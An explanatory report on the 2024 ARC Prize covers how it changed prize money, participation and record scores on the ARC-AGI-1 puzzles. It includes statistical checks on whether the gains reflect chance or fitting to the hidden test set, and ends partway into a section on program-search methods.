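# How the 2024 ARC Prize affected research effort and scores on the ARC puzzles

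## What are the ARC puzzles, and where did scores stand before June 2024?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of 1,000 visual puzzles that test whether a person or a computer program can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the puzzles by hand and introduced them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted a test that a machine could not do well on merely by having seen many similar problems. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice, but for years AI systems could solve only a small share.

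On 11 June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, who headed AI at the software company Zapier, opened a competition with more than $1 million in prizes for programs that solve the puzzles (ARC Prize, 2024). It ran for five months on Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score on the hidden test puzzles rose from about a third to 55.5% in that time. The organisers also renamed the corpus ARC-AGI, after "artificial general intelligence". The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1 because a harder set in the same format followed in March 2025. In 2026 the organisers verified scores of about 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for the best AI models.

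### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC puzzle, which researchers call a task, consists of coloured grids. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, though they typically measure about nine by ten, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver first sees a few demonstration pairs, usually three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input and has to build the matching output, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every cell.

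An entrant in the first ARC competition, held in 2020, described one such task in Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*. The inputs are mostly empty grids with some blue and red squares. The outputs keep those squares and add orange squares directly above, below, left and right of each blue one, and yellow squares at the four diagonal corners of each red one. A person who compares the pairs soon sees that the colour of a square determines what is added around it, and that its position on the grid does not matter. They can then solve the test by making the same additions to its input and leaving everything else unchanged.

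That rule requires no language or schooling. Chollet limited the tasks to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have from very early in life: that objects hold together, that agents pursue goals, how to count to about ten, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment. The tasks are hard for a programmer because each has its own rule. The 2020 entrant had tried to write a library of general operations (cut out an object, recolour it, rotate it) that a program could combine into solutions, and remarked that "put orange on four sides" was too much of a one-off to belong in a general library.

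A task counts as solved only if every cell of the output is correct, so a grid with one wrong cell scores the same as a blank one. Even a correct grid does not prove that the solver found the rule the task's designer intended. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises most AI studies for reporting only accuracy and treating it as a good proxy for competence.

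The 2024 competition allowed two attempts at each test grid. Chollet's original rules allowed three, to account for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in filling in the grid.

### The four sets of tasks

Chollet and colleagues divide ARC-AGI-1 into four sets.

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400, on the whole easier | Everyone | Learning the format and the basic concepts |
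| Public evaluation set | 400, harder | Everyone | Researchers' tests of their own systems |
| Semi-private set | 100 | Unpublished, but they pass through the servers of companies whose models take the test | Testing commercial models |
| Private set | 100 | Nobody outside the organisers | Official competition scores |

Official records use the private set because the tasks in the other three sets are more exposed. Developers can study the public tasks and write what they learn into their programs, and a language model's training text may include the published answers. The semi-private tasks are safer, but a company that receives them as queries could in principle keep them. For the private tasks, entrants instead submit their programs to Kaggle, which runs them without an internet connection.

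A score on one set of ARC puzzles can't be converted into a score on another, so a percentage means little without the name of the set. In December 2024, ARC Prize (2024) conceded that the sets probably differ in difficulty for people, though the evidence was anecdotal. In its results table, one system scored 62.8% on the public evaluation set and 47.5% on the semi-private set, while another scored 42% and 43%.

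The private set also has weaknesses. It has 100 tasks, so each one is worth a full percentage point. The tasks have not changed since 2019, and by the end of 2024 entrants had made on the order of 10,000 submissions against them. Entrants get a score for each submission, which they can use to learn about the hidden tasks. As the 2020 entrant described, a competitor can guess at a kind of task that might be in the set, add code for it, and remove the code if the score does not change. In 2020 the live leaderboard used all 100 hidden tasks, and the organisers held none back for a final check. Keeping the tasks secret therefore stopped entrants from memorising answers, but did less to stop them from gradually fitting their programs to these 100 puzzles.

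### How well people do

In Chollet's first, small check on human ability, three people with high IQs, who did not confer, solved every task between them. Two people later took the private set and scored 97% and 98%, and each task was solved by at least one of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' next technical report, repeats this result. Two testers are enough to show that the tasks can be solved, but far too few to show what an ordinary person would score, so the launch announcement went well beyond this evidence in calling the puzzles "easy for humans".

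*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, appeared three months after the launch. It recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and covered all 800 public tasks. Each worker received five random tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit per task, and learned after every attempt whether the answer was right. On the public evaluation set, the average worker solved 47.8% of tasks on the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. An earlier study from the same university had found about 84%, but it used only 40 tasks, all from the easier training set.

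Individual scores varied widely around the average. About a third of the participants solved every evaluation task they tried, and one in six solved none. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation tasks, 242 left incomplete data, many because they dropped out, so LeGris and colleagues also give a range for the average, from 55.9% if every missing task counts as a failure to 68.9% if every one counts as a success. The average also depends on motivation. Participants earned a flat $10 with a possible $1 bonus, and the researchers say that the average describes how a paid worker on that site will typically do at that rate and is not a universal measure of human ability.

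In the same study, however, about ten people attempted each of the 400 evaluation tasks, and at least one of them solved it in all but five cases (98.8%). If only each person's first two attempts count, the figure is 97.8%.

The 98.8% figure pools the results of ten people, and it shows that people picked more or less at random can solve the tasks. A program in a competition is a single contestant, so the better measure of whether it has caught up with an ordinary person is the workers' average within two attempts, about 60%. Even that comparison is loose, because the workers saw the public tasks while the official scores come from the private ones, and because the workers knew when their first answer was wrong. On any reasonable reading, a program that solved 34% of the private tasks was behind the average worker, but by much less than the 97% and 98% figures suggest.

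### Record scores from 2020 to the launch

The first ARC competition opened on Kaggle in February 2020. TechTalks reported at the time that Chollet thought a smart, motivated person could solve 5 to 10% of the hidden tasks in a few weeks, but did not expect a full solution within ten years. According to a 2020 entrant, the organisers doubted that anyone would solve even 20 of the 100 tasks. The winner, competing as icecuber, solved 21 with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations.

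The official figure for that result is 20.6%, which is odd for a test with 100 tasks. Probably a few tasks have more than one test grid and the scoring counted grids, since 21 correct out of 102 is 20.6%. The later record of 34.3% also fits a total of 102 grids, with 35 correct.

Chollet and colleagues report that the record rose after 2020 to 28.5%, then 31.4%, then 34.3%. They don't say who set the first two of these records. MindsAI, a team led by Jack Cole, scored the 34.3%. In 2022 and 2023, Chollet also ran two smaller contests, called ARCathons, with Lab42, a non-profit AI laboratory in Davos. In *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), members of MindsAI write that an early version of their method took first place in the 2023 ARCathon.

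Accounts of the 2024 competition give the starting score as either 33% or 34%, both achieved by MindsAI. The technical report and the organisers' December summary use 33%, the team's score at the end of the 2023 competition. The launch announcement and ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) use 34%, the record on the day the 2024 competition opened. The difference is about one puzzle. The opening-day figure of 34.3% is the better baseline for measuring how scores changed during the competition.

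The change in the number of attempts, from three to two, matters slightly more. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell confirms in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the 2020 contest kept the original rule, which allowed three answers per task and required only one to be correct. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) still gave three as the limit in February 2024. So icecuber's 20.6% was scored under easier rules than the results of late 2024, though it is hard to say exactly how much easier. LeGris and colleagues found that a second guess raised the scores of two systems built on language models by 1.4 and 3.5 points on the public evaluation set, and a third guess would normally add less than a second. With two guesses, icecuber might have solved one or two fewer puzzles in 2020, which would make the later rise a little steeper than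 it looks.

The record rose from 20.6% to 34.3% in four years, a gain of under 14 points. The organisers said at the launch that progress was slowing. The gains between their charted records did shrink, from about eight points to about three and then three again, but three gains on a 100-task test are weak evidence of a trend. Mitchell notes in a 2024 essay, *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, that a combination of the two best entries from 2020 scored 31%. Measured from there, four years of further work had added only about three puzzles.

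Language models improved enormously over the same four years, but their ARC scores rose little. GPT-3, which OpenAI released soon after the first contest, failed the tasks completely, according to the 2020 entrant. In 2024 Mitchell put the score of language models without elaborate prompting at around 10%, even on the easier training set.

### Neglect or difficulty?

Scores may have risen so slowly because methods already within reach had too few capable people working on them, too little computing power or too little sharing of results. Or the puzzles may have been too hard for the ideas and models of the time, so that more effort would not have helped.

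Some evidence suggests that ARC was neglected. Mitchell writes that before the prize it had a small and devoted following, and that most people in AI barely knew of it or paid it any attention. The 2020 entrant was disappointed that so many competitors had independently built nearly the same library of grid operations. Other evidence suggests that the puzzles were hard. Chollet forecast ten years or more, and claimed in 2019 that no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful headway. According to the organisers' December summary, the 2020 teams together solved 49% of the private tasks, although no single program came close to that score. This fits both explanations, because programs could already solve nearly half the test in the first year, but no team solved the rest.

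If scores were low mainly because researchers had neglected the puzzles, money and attention should have brought quick gains from known methods. If the main cause was difficulty, scores should have risen only with new ideas or better models, whatever the size of the prize. Neglect could explain the low scores on some tasks and difficulty on others. Because AI models kept improving during 2024 regardless of the competition, a jump in scores after the launch isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

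## What did the prize change in money, participants and attention?

A rise in scores after June 2024 can be evidence of earlier neglect only if the puzzles received much more effort than before. The prize money on offer grew more than fiftyfold between the 2020 and 2024 competitions, while the number of teams grew by a little over half. Neither figure directly measures how much skilled work went into the puzzles. Most of the evidence that capable people took them up in 2024 comes from the organisers, who wanted the prize to look like a success.

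### Who launched the prize, and why

Mike Knoop ran product and engineering at Zapier until 2022, when a paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets language models to reason in steps, surprised him so much that he gave up the role to work on AI. He wanted to know whether AI was on course for general intelligence, and found that scores on most tests were approaching human level at an increasing pace. He expected the same of ARC, which he had first heard Chollet explain on a podcast in 2020, and was startled to find that progress there had slowed. He told this story two weeks after the prize launched, in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* (2024).

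Knoop then asked friends and researchers in the San Francisco area what they knew about ARC. About nine in ten had heard of Chollet, who has a large following on Twitter, but only one or two in ten had heard of ARC. Perhaps half of those had confused it with one of several other AI tests of the same name. The poll was informal, and Knoop did not say how many people he asked, but Melanie Mitchell, who had no part in running the prize, also wrote that ARC had a small following.

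When Knoop asked Chollet why so few people knew the test, Chollet answered, in effect, that it was hard. Researchers usually hear of a benchmark after someone makes progress on it and publishes a paper, which attracts others who publish in turn. This never happened with ARC. Knoop added that someone at a large laboratory who looked at the puzzles would probably decide that it was too early to work on them, or that they were a toy. If this account is right, difficulty helped cause the neglect, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two on progress before 2024. Knoop did know of a handful of large AI laboratories that had tried the puzzles several years earlier, with weaker models, so the neglect was not complete.

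Knoop believed that prizes work very well in the narrow set of cases where a field is short of ideas, one person or a small team could supply the missing idea, and others can quickly check the result and build on it. He thought ARC was such a case. In early 2024 he recruited Greg Kamradt to help run the contest. Kamradt writes in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me* (2024) that they modelled it on the Scroll Prize of the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, which rewarded people for reading carbonised Roman scrolls.

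At the launch, ARC Prize listed three goals:

- to increase the number of people working on frontier research into artificial general intelligence (AGI)
- to popularise an objective measure of progress towards AGI
- to solve the ARC puzzles and learn something new about the nature of intelligence

The organisers also argued that the success of language models had drawn researchers away from new architectures and algorithms, and that the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so outsiders could not build on them. According to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*, Chollet wanted to steer research back towards systems that can adapt to unfamiliar situations.

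Two of the three goals concern people and publicity, and the organisers could have achieved both without any improvement in scores. Some critics objected that $1 million was trivial beside the value of AGI. In an update the day after the launch (ARC Prize, 2024), Knoop replied that the money was meant to raise awareness and so inspire researchers to try new ideas, and that a small sum could help a lot with that.

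### The terms

The Grand Prize was for teams that scored at least 85% on the private set within the competition's computing limits, and up to five teams could share it. It was $500,000 at launch. The organisers had promised to raise it if nobody had won after three months, and on 17 September they increased it to $600,000 and the awards for research papers from $50,000 to $75,000. The teams with the five best eligible scores shared a further $50,000.

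At the launch, the organisers equated the 85% threshold with average human performance on the public evaluation set, until a reader pointed out that the published studies had tested people only on the easier training set. Knoop corrected the claim the next day and called the target "somewhat arbitrary", but defended it as high enough to count as a solution and low enough to allow for flaws in the tasks. LeGris and colleagues later found that paid workers averaged about 60%, which suggests that the Grand Prize required much more than ordinary human performance.

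Each submission could run for up to 12 hours on a single P100, a graphics processor that Nvidia introduced in 2016. The ban on internet access, which protected the private tasks, also ruled out commercial models such as GPT-4. Knoop said the limit on computing was meant to reward efficiency, because a program with unlimited computing could try every possible rule, which is not how people solve the puzzles.

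When the organisers raised the prize money, they also raised the limit on running time from five hours to 12 and provided a more powerful processor. In 2023, the program that set the record of 34% had used all five hours. Programs that had been short of time could therefore have scored higher in 2024 even if nobody had worked any harder.

Teams had to put their code and methods in the public domain, in reproducible form, to collect any prize. The organisers wanted to counter the secrecy of the large laboratories, and said that if someone solved ARC privately, they would keep the prize open until someone else solved it publicly. MindsAI finished with the highest score, 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code, so the first prize of $25,000 went to the ARChitects, who had scored 53.5%.

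People who wanted to use commercial models had a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub. It ranked systems on the public evaluation set, and the organisers checked high scores on the semi-private set. It allowed internet access and far more computing, but ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* explained that it offered no prizes. The organisers only refunded the cost of verifying a result.

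### Money offered and money paid

The headline figure of "over $1 million" covered more than prizes. By September 2024 the organisers had announced $600,000 for the Grand Prize, $75,000 for papers and $50,000 for scores. They had also set aside about $150,000 for the second leaderboard, $75,000 for events and $75,000 for a new version of the puzzles. The total was about $1,025,000, of which contestants could win $725,000. Knoop said that he had personally put $1 million into the pool.

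No team reached 85%, so the organisers did not award the Grand Prize. Their summary of the results (ARC Prize, 2024) lists five score awards of between $5,000 and $25,000, three main paper awards of $50,000, $20,000 and $5,000, and $2,500 for each of five runner-up papers. These awards total $137,500, a little over an eighth of the headline figure. The best paper earned twice as much as the best score, which fits the organisers' stated wish for new ideas.

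The unpaid prize money may still have motivated people, since contestants respond to what they think they could win. But the Grand Prize was unlikely to be won from the start, and Knoop said in June that he would be surprised if anyone reached 85% that year. A team that agreed with him was competing for $25,000 with its program and perhaps $50,000 with a paper. Without the Grand Prize, the 2024 contest offered about $125,000, only a little more than the $100,000 offered at each of the two previous ARCathons.

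### Teams and entries

The figures below for prize money and the 2020 teams come from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a later test in the series. The ARCathon team counts come from the history on ARC Prize's website. A dash marks a missing count.

| Competition | When it ran | Prize money offered | Teams | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle contest, 2020 | From February 2020 | $20,000 | 913 | – |
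| ARCathon 2022 | During 2022 | $100,000 | 118 | – |
| ARCathon 2023 | During 2023 | $100,000 | More than 265 | – |
| ARC Prize 2024 | 11 June to 10 November 2024 (five months) | Over $1 million | 1,430 | 17,789 |

Participation grew much less than the prize money. Between the two Kaggle contests, the money on offer rose about 51-fold, while the number of teams rose about 1.6-fold. Counting only the $725,000 that contestants could win, the increase in money was 36-fold.

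The 2024 competition offered ten times as much money as the 2023 ARCathon and drew about five times as many teams. Much of the increase in teams may have come from the return to Kaggle, where many people regularly enter data-science contests. The 2020 contest, also on Kaggle, drew more than three times as many teams as the 2023 ARCathon with a fifth of the money. It is therefore the better comparison for participation, although the ARCathons show how small the active community had become just before the prize.

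Teams joined gradually over the first three months. A day after the launch, 700 people had signed up on Kaggle but 30 teams had a score. After 11 days there were 4,406 sign-ups, 183 teams and 706 entries, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 1* (2024). Evidently most people who signed up had not yet submitted anything. In its three-month update, ARC Prize (2024) counted 921 teams and 7,368 entries by 17 September.

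More than a third of the final number of teams, and nearly three-fifths of the entries, arrived in the eight weeks after that update. Entries averaged about 530 a week until mid-September and about 1,350 a week afterwards. Contestants often leave their work until near the deadline, and the organisers toured universities in the same weeks as they raised the prize, so the timing alone can't show that the extra money brought people in.

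The number of teams is also a poor measure of how much work they did. A team may be one person who uploads someone else's published program once, or several specialists who work on the problem for months. Knoop said that about 300 teams had tried ARC in 2023, and that to his knowledge nearly all were individuals or outsiders to AI research, with backgrounds in fields such as mechanical engineering, video-game programming and physics. A few experienced research groups joining in 2024 would barely change the total but might greatly increase the amount of skilled effort.

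The count also excludes work done outside Kaggle. Ryan Greenblatt's system, which held one of the top places on the second leaderboard in June but could not win a prize, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs for the puzzles. Knoop put the cost of a run at about $10,000, half the 2020 prize fund.

### How few teams were competitive

In September the organisers also published a breakdown of the scores. Anyone could download open-source code that scored 26% on the private set without modification. Only 17 of the 921 teams (less than 2%) had beaten that score, and only four had reached 30%.

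The rise from 913 teams in 2020 to 1,430 in 2024 is a poor guide to how many people were seriously trying to beat the record. After three months, a prize worth over $1 million had produced only a small number of competitive teams, and without the same breakdown for 2020, it is unclear whether there were more of them than in the first contest. The organisers wrote that only a few teams were competitive and that they needed "more exploration from more people", and they set aside $75,000 for events to find those people.

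The prize was meant to encourage new approaches, which may score lower than a well-tuned old one for months before overtaking it. A low score therefore does not always mean a lack of effort or skill. The number of high-scoring teams grew before the deadline. By November, at least six had scored 37% or more: the five score-prize winners and MindsAI.

### Press, podcasts and universities

The organisers publicised the prize on their website and in the media. They put playable puzzles on their home page so that visitors could see how easy the tasks were for people. Next to the puzzles was a chart showing how slowly AI scores had risen. Chollet and Knoop appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's technology podcast on launch day, and other interviews followed, including The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*. The organisers' lists of coverage also include *Time*, *Nature*, *New Scientist*, Reuters and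 *Forbes*.

The prize's organizers reported 675,000 views on social media on the first day. In September they wrote that "millions of people" now knew of the prize, without explaining how they arrived at that figure, and that over half a million had seen the ARC results they published for OpenAI's o1 models. Views are a weak measure of research interest, since most people who see a post about a puzzle never write a program to solve it. Far fewer people took a further step. At the end of the year, ARC Prize (2025) reported 6,700 newsletter subscribers and 3,400 members of its Discord chat group, which had 1,146 members eleven days after the launch.

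Some independent evidence comes from Mitchell, who wrote in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* in the summer of 2024 that many more people had started paying attention to ARC in the previous couple of months, which she attributed to the new competition and its prize money. She gave no figure, and nobody seems to have repeated Knoop's poll after the launch, so it is fairly certain that awareness among researchers rose, but not by how much.

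Some of the attention also came too late to affect the competition. The organisers visited 14 American universities in the autumn, on a tour planned for October, but entries closed on 10 November, which left students little time to build a system from scratch. In January 2025 Knoop and Chollet wrote that nearly everyone in technology had now heard of the benchmark, but they dated this to their test of OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out in December, after the competition had ended.

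### Papers and start-ups

The competition drew 47 paper submissions. These were award entries rather than peer-reviewed publications, but they show how many methods were written up for others to use, which the team count does not. The 2025 contest attracted almost the same number of teams, but *ARC Prize 2025* reports that paper submissions rose to 90. The increase suggests that interest among researchers kept growing after the number of contestants had levelled off.

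In December 2024 the organisers said they knew of at least seven well-funded start-ups that had "shifted priorities" to work on ARC, and that several large corporate laboratories had told them of internal projects. Knoop called the start-ups the big surprise of the year. A month later the organisers counted at least eight efforts by organisations with more than $1 million in funding. They named four, Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica, and said the other four were working in secret.

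If the claim is right, the companies behind these efforts had at least $8 million between them, far more than the prize fund. The claim is hard to check because the organisers did not say how many people each company assigned to the puzzles, how much computing they used, or what they would have done without the prize. Outsiders cannot ask the half whose names were withheld. A start-up already working on machine reasoning might have tried ARC anyway, and might have described this to the organisers as a change of priorities.

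The prize money probably attracted few start-ups. The organisers acknowledged that the rule on publishing code did not suit such companies, and cited MindsAI's decision to keep its code private as evidence. A company that hopes to sell its method has little reason to publish it for $25,000. Publicity is more likely to have attracted start-ups, because the contest had made ARC well known and a small company could use it to show investors and customers what it could do.

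## How fast did scores on the hidden tasks rise after the launch?

MindsAI held the record on the private set when the competition opened, at 34.3%, and again when entries closed five months later, at 55.5%. The team set at least four other records in between, and every score in this table is theirs.

| Date in 2024 | Best private-set score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June (launch) | 34.3% | – |
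| By 22 June | 39% | 4.7 points |
| 19 July | 41% | 2 points |
| 22 July | 43% | 2 points |
| By 30 August | About 46% | 3 points |
| 17 September | 46% | None |
| 10 November (close) | 55.5% | 9.5 points |

The first jump came within 11 days of the launch, when ARC Prize congratulated Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel of MindsAI on reaching 39%. Some of the work behind that score probably predates the prize. Four weeks later, ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 3* announced 41%, the first score above 40% on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 4* (2024) reprinted Cole's post from 22 July, "We will miss you 42. 43 now", so the team evidently passed through 42% in the three days after the 41% announcement.

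MindsAI was still at 43% on 2 August, according to ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 5* (2024). The end-of-August record of 46% is inferred from ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 6* (2024), which announced a "13% increase" without giving the score. An earlier issue had described the rise to 43% as 10%, so the organisers were apparently counting percentage points from a starting score of 33%. An increase of 13 points would bring the record to 46%, which is the figure ARC Prize gave in its September update.

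In that update the organisers wrote that the large prize had cleared the field of "low hanging fruit" and that current approaches would not reach the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The record did stay below 85%, but it rose another 9.5 points in the remaining eight weeks, nearly half of the whole gain. Its average rise went from about 3.6 points a month before the update to about 5.3 after it, so progress was not levelling off when the competition ended. No dated record survives for the steps between 46% and 55.5%, and another team may have led for a time in the autumn.

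### The final standings

The published results list the five prize-winning teams, with a note on MindsAI.

| Place | Team | Private-set score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not ranked | MindsAI | 55.5% | None |
| 1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 |
| 2 | Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 |
| 3 | alijs | 40% | $5,000 |
| 4 | William Wu | 37% | $5,000 |
| 5 | PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 |

MindsAI is unranked and won no prize because it kept its code private. Teams had two weeks after submissions closed to publish their code, and ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) stated that only teams that did so were eligible for the leaderboard and prizes. If other teams with good scores also kept their code private, the table would not show them.

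First prize went to the second-best score, which surprised people who had tried to predict the result. On the forecasting website Good Judgment Open, 45 forecasters answered the question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024). Their final forecast gave a 94% chance that the first-prize winner would score between 55% and 70%, and a 2% chance that it would score between 40% and 55%, as it did. They had presumably seen MindsAI leading the public leaderboard and assumed it would win the prize.

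Both top teams also report private-set scores higher than their official ones. The ARChitects had a stronger version of their program still running when the deadline passed. *The LLM ARChitect* (Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann) reports that this version scored 56.5%, which would have put the team ahead of MindsAI if it had finished in time. MindsAI's paper, *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, reports 58% for the final version of the team's system. Neither score is in the official standings, so the figure for the end of the competition remains 55.5%.

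The rapid rise in the record was the work of two teams, MindsAI and the ARChitects. The second-prize entry scored 40%, which was 13.5 points below the ARChitects and a level MindsAI had passed in July. All the other teams in the table finished between 3 and 6 points above the record at launch.

### The pace before and after the launch

The record rose by 13.7 points in the about four years between the first contest in 2020 and the launch of the prize, then by 21.2 points in the five months from the launch to the close. The average monthly gain increased about 15-fold, from 0.29 points to 4.2 points.

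Percentage points can mislead, however, because the same improvement in a program tends to raise its score more in the middle of the scale than at either end. Near the bottom, a program may improve a good deal before it solves anything new, and near the top, the few remaining tasks are usually the hardest. The 2024 gains fell in the middle, which could make the programs' improvement look larger than it was.

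A standard correction is to convert each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (tasks solved divided by tasks failed). For a score *p*, written as a fraction, the log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

The odds of solving a hidden task doubled in the four years before the launch, from 0.26 (the 2020 winner's score of 20.6%) to 0.52 (MindsAI's 34.3%). They then rose 2.4-fold in five months, to 1.25 (MindsAI's 55.5%).

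| | 2020 to June 2024 | June to November 2024 | Ratio of monthly gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 48 months | 5 months | – |
| Gain in points | 13.7 | 21.2 | – |
| Points per month | 0.29 | 4.2 | About 15 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.70 | 0.87 | – |
| Log-odds per month | 0.015 | 0.174 | About 12 |

The correction lowers the ratio from 15 to 12. Other reasonable changes lower it a little further. If the end point is the ARChitects' 53.5%, which anyone can reproduce, the ratio in log-odds is about 11. Subtracting two tasks from the 2020 winner's score, to adjust for the third attempt that the rules then allowed, makes the earlier rise steeper and lowers the ratio to just over 10. Both changes together bring it to about 9. The ratio exceeds 50 if the starting point is instead the 31% that the two best entries of 2020 reached in combination, but comparing a combination of two programs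 with a later single one is hardly fair.

The record rose roughly ten times as fast during the competition as before it, but this compares one busy contest with a four-year average that includes long quiet stretches. The 2020 Kaggle contest had taken the record from nothing to 20.6%, almost the same number of points as the 2024 contest added. Those first 20 points were presumably the easiest on the test. The 2024 contest was the first to add that many points after years of slow progress.

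### Could chance explain the rise?

A different set of 100 tasks would have given somewhat different scores. If the tasks are a random sample of ARC puzzles, the standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share solved and *n* is the number of tasks. For a score of 55.5%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a program with that score could easily have scored anywhere from 46% to 65% on another 100 tasks of the same kind.

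Most of the steps in the timeline are smaller than that. The rise from 41% to 43% in July is almost no evidence that MindsAI's program had become better at ARC puzzles in general, since it amounts to two more solved tasks and the same program's score may vary by that much between runs.

Chance alone would rarely produce a rise as large as the full 21 points if MindsAI had taken the test in June and November on two separate sets of 100 tasks. The errors of the two scores, 4.7 and 5.0 points, would then combine to 6.9 points (the square root of the sum of their squares), and the rise is about three times that.

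Both programs ran on the same tasks, which makes the comparison more reliable. If the private set contains unusually easy puzzles, both scores are too high, and most of the error disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on tasks that one program solved and the other failed. If the later program solved *b* tasks that the earlier one failed, and failed *c* tasks that the earlier one solved, the standard error of the difference is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*, where *n* is the total number of tasks.

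Chance in which tasks were selected for the hidden set cannot plausibly explain the rise. If the November program solved every task its predecessor had solved and 21 more, the standard error of the rise is 4.1 points, and the rise is five times that. If it instead gained 31 tasks and lost 10, the standard error is 6.0 points, and the rise is still about three and a half times that.

A simpler, rougher check is to compare these scores with the 2020 results. Together, the 2020 teams solved 49% of the hidden tasks. By November 2024, two teams had each beaten that with a single entry.

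### Could the programs have been fitted to the test?

Using the same 100 tasks every time reduces the effect of chance but increases the risk that entrants gradually fit their programs to those tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that entrants received about 10,000 scores on the private set from 2020 to 2024.

The estimate may be too low, because the 2024 competition alone drew 17,789 entries. Both figures can be right, since many entries crash or run out of time and never receive a score, but the number of scores was certainly large.

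Because of this danger, the organisers cut each team's limit from five entries a day to three, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) reported in early July. A team that made three entries a day for five months would still have received more than 400 scores.

A team can fit its system to the hidden tasks without deliberately probing them. If it tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to keep one whose score on these tasks was raised by luck. For example, suppose a team submits 400 versions of equal ability, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best will score about three points above the average. A record is always a best score, so every figure in the timeline, including the 34.3% at the start, probably has some upward bias of this kind.

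The ARChitects, a careful team, came to depend on the hidden tasks to evaluate their two strongest models. To measure progress on their own computers, they held back 100 of the 400 public evaluation tasks and trained on the rest, and a version of their system solved 72.5 of the 100. But they trained the two strongest models on all 400, which Franzen and colleagues acknowledge left the Kaggle score as the only evaluation. The 72.5% score cannot show whether the private-set scores are inflated, because the public tasks are generally easier for programs.

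A better test is to run the finished programs on the semi-private set, because Kaggle entrants received no scores on it to guide their work. ARC Prize ran the 2020 winner's program on this new set in June 2024, and Chollet and colleagues later published a score for the ARChitects' program.

| Program | Private set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber, winner in 2020 | 20.6% | 17.0% |
| the ARChitects, winners in 2024 | 53.5% | 56.0% |
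| Difference | 32.9 points | 39.0 points |

The ARChitects' program scored 2.5 points higher on the new tasks than on the private ones, and the gap between the 2020 and 2024 winners widened from 33 points to 39. If the ARChitects had mainly fitted their program to the private tasks, its score should have dropped on the new ones. These results are the best evidence that the rise reflects a real improvement on ARC puzzles and not just on the 100 that entrants had been working against since 2020.

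The check is imprecise because these scores come from separate sets of tasks, so their errors do not cancel. The difference between the ARChitects' scores on the two sets has a standard error of about 7 points. Their 53.5% could easily be inflated by two or three points without anyone noticing, but it is unlikely to be inflated by ten or more. The semi-private tasks might also be easier, which would hide some fitting. The 2020 program did slightly worse on them, which suggests they are not easier, but this is weak evidence because it is only one program and it works very differently.

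Scores also rose outside the Kaggle contest. On the second leaderboard, which was open to commercial models, the best semi-private score rose from 43% in June to 53.6% in early December, according to ARC Prize. Those systems did not compete on the private set, so fitting to it cannot explain their gains.

The recheck covers the 2020 and 2024 winners but not the two scores that define the rise during the competition, 34.3% and 55.5%. MindsAI set both, and the organisers' semi-private table has no result for the team. With the ARChitects' 53.5% as the end point, the rise since June is 19 points instead of 21.

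## Which methods raised the scores, and how do they work?

The two highest scores on the private set in 2024 came from test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains a language model on the puzzles it is about to answer. On the leaderboard for commercial models, the best entry had a language model write hundreds of small programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that worked. The 2020 winner also searched for programs, but it had no language model to propose them, so it tried combinations in bulk.

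### Program search in 2020

icecuber's winning program of 2020 worked from a hand-written library of grid operations, such as rotating a grid or recolouring a shape. The program applies every operation to the demonstration inputs, then applies every operation to each result, and so on. When a sequence of operations turns every demonstration input into the right output, the program runs that sequence on the test input and submits the result.

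The program can discard any sequence of operations that fails on a demonstration pair, since that sequence cannot be the rule. But the number of sequences grows very fast with their length. If a library has 100 operations and a computer can test 100,000 sequences a second, testing every four-operation sequence takes about 17 minutes, and testing every five-operation sequence takes about 28 hours.

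| Steps in the sequence | Possible sequences | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.001 seconds |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 3 | 1 million | 10 seconds |
| 4 | 100 million | 17 minutes |
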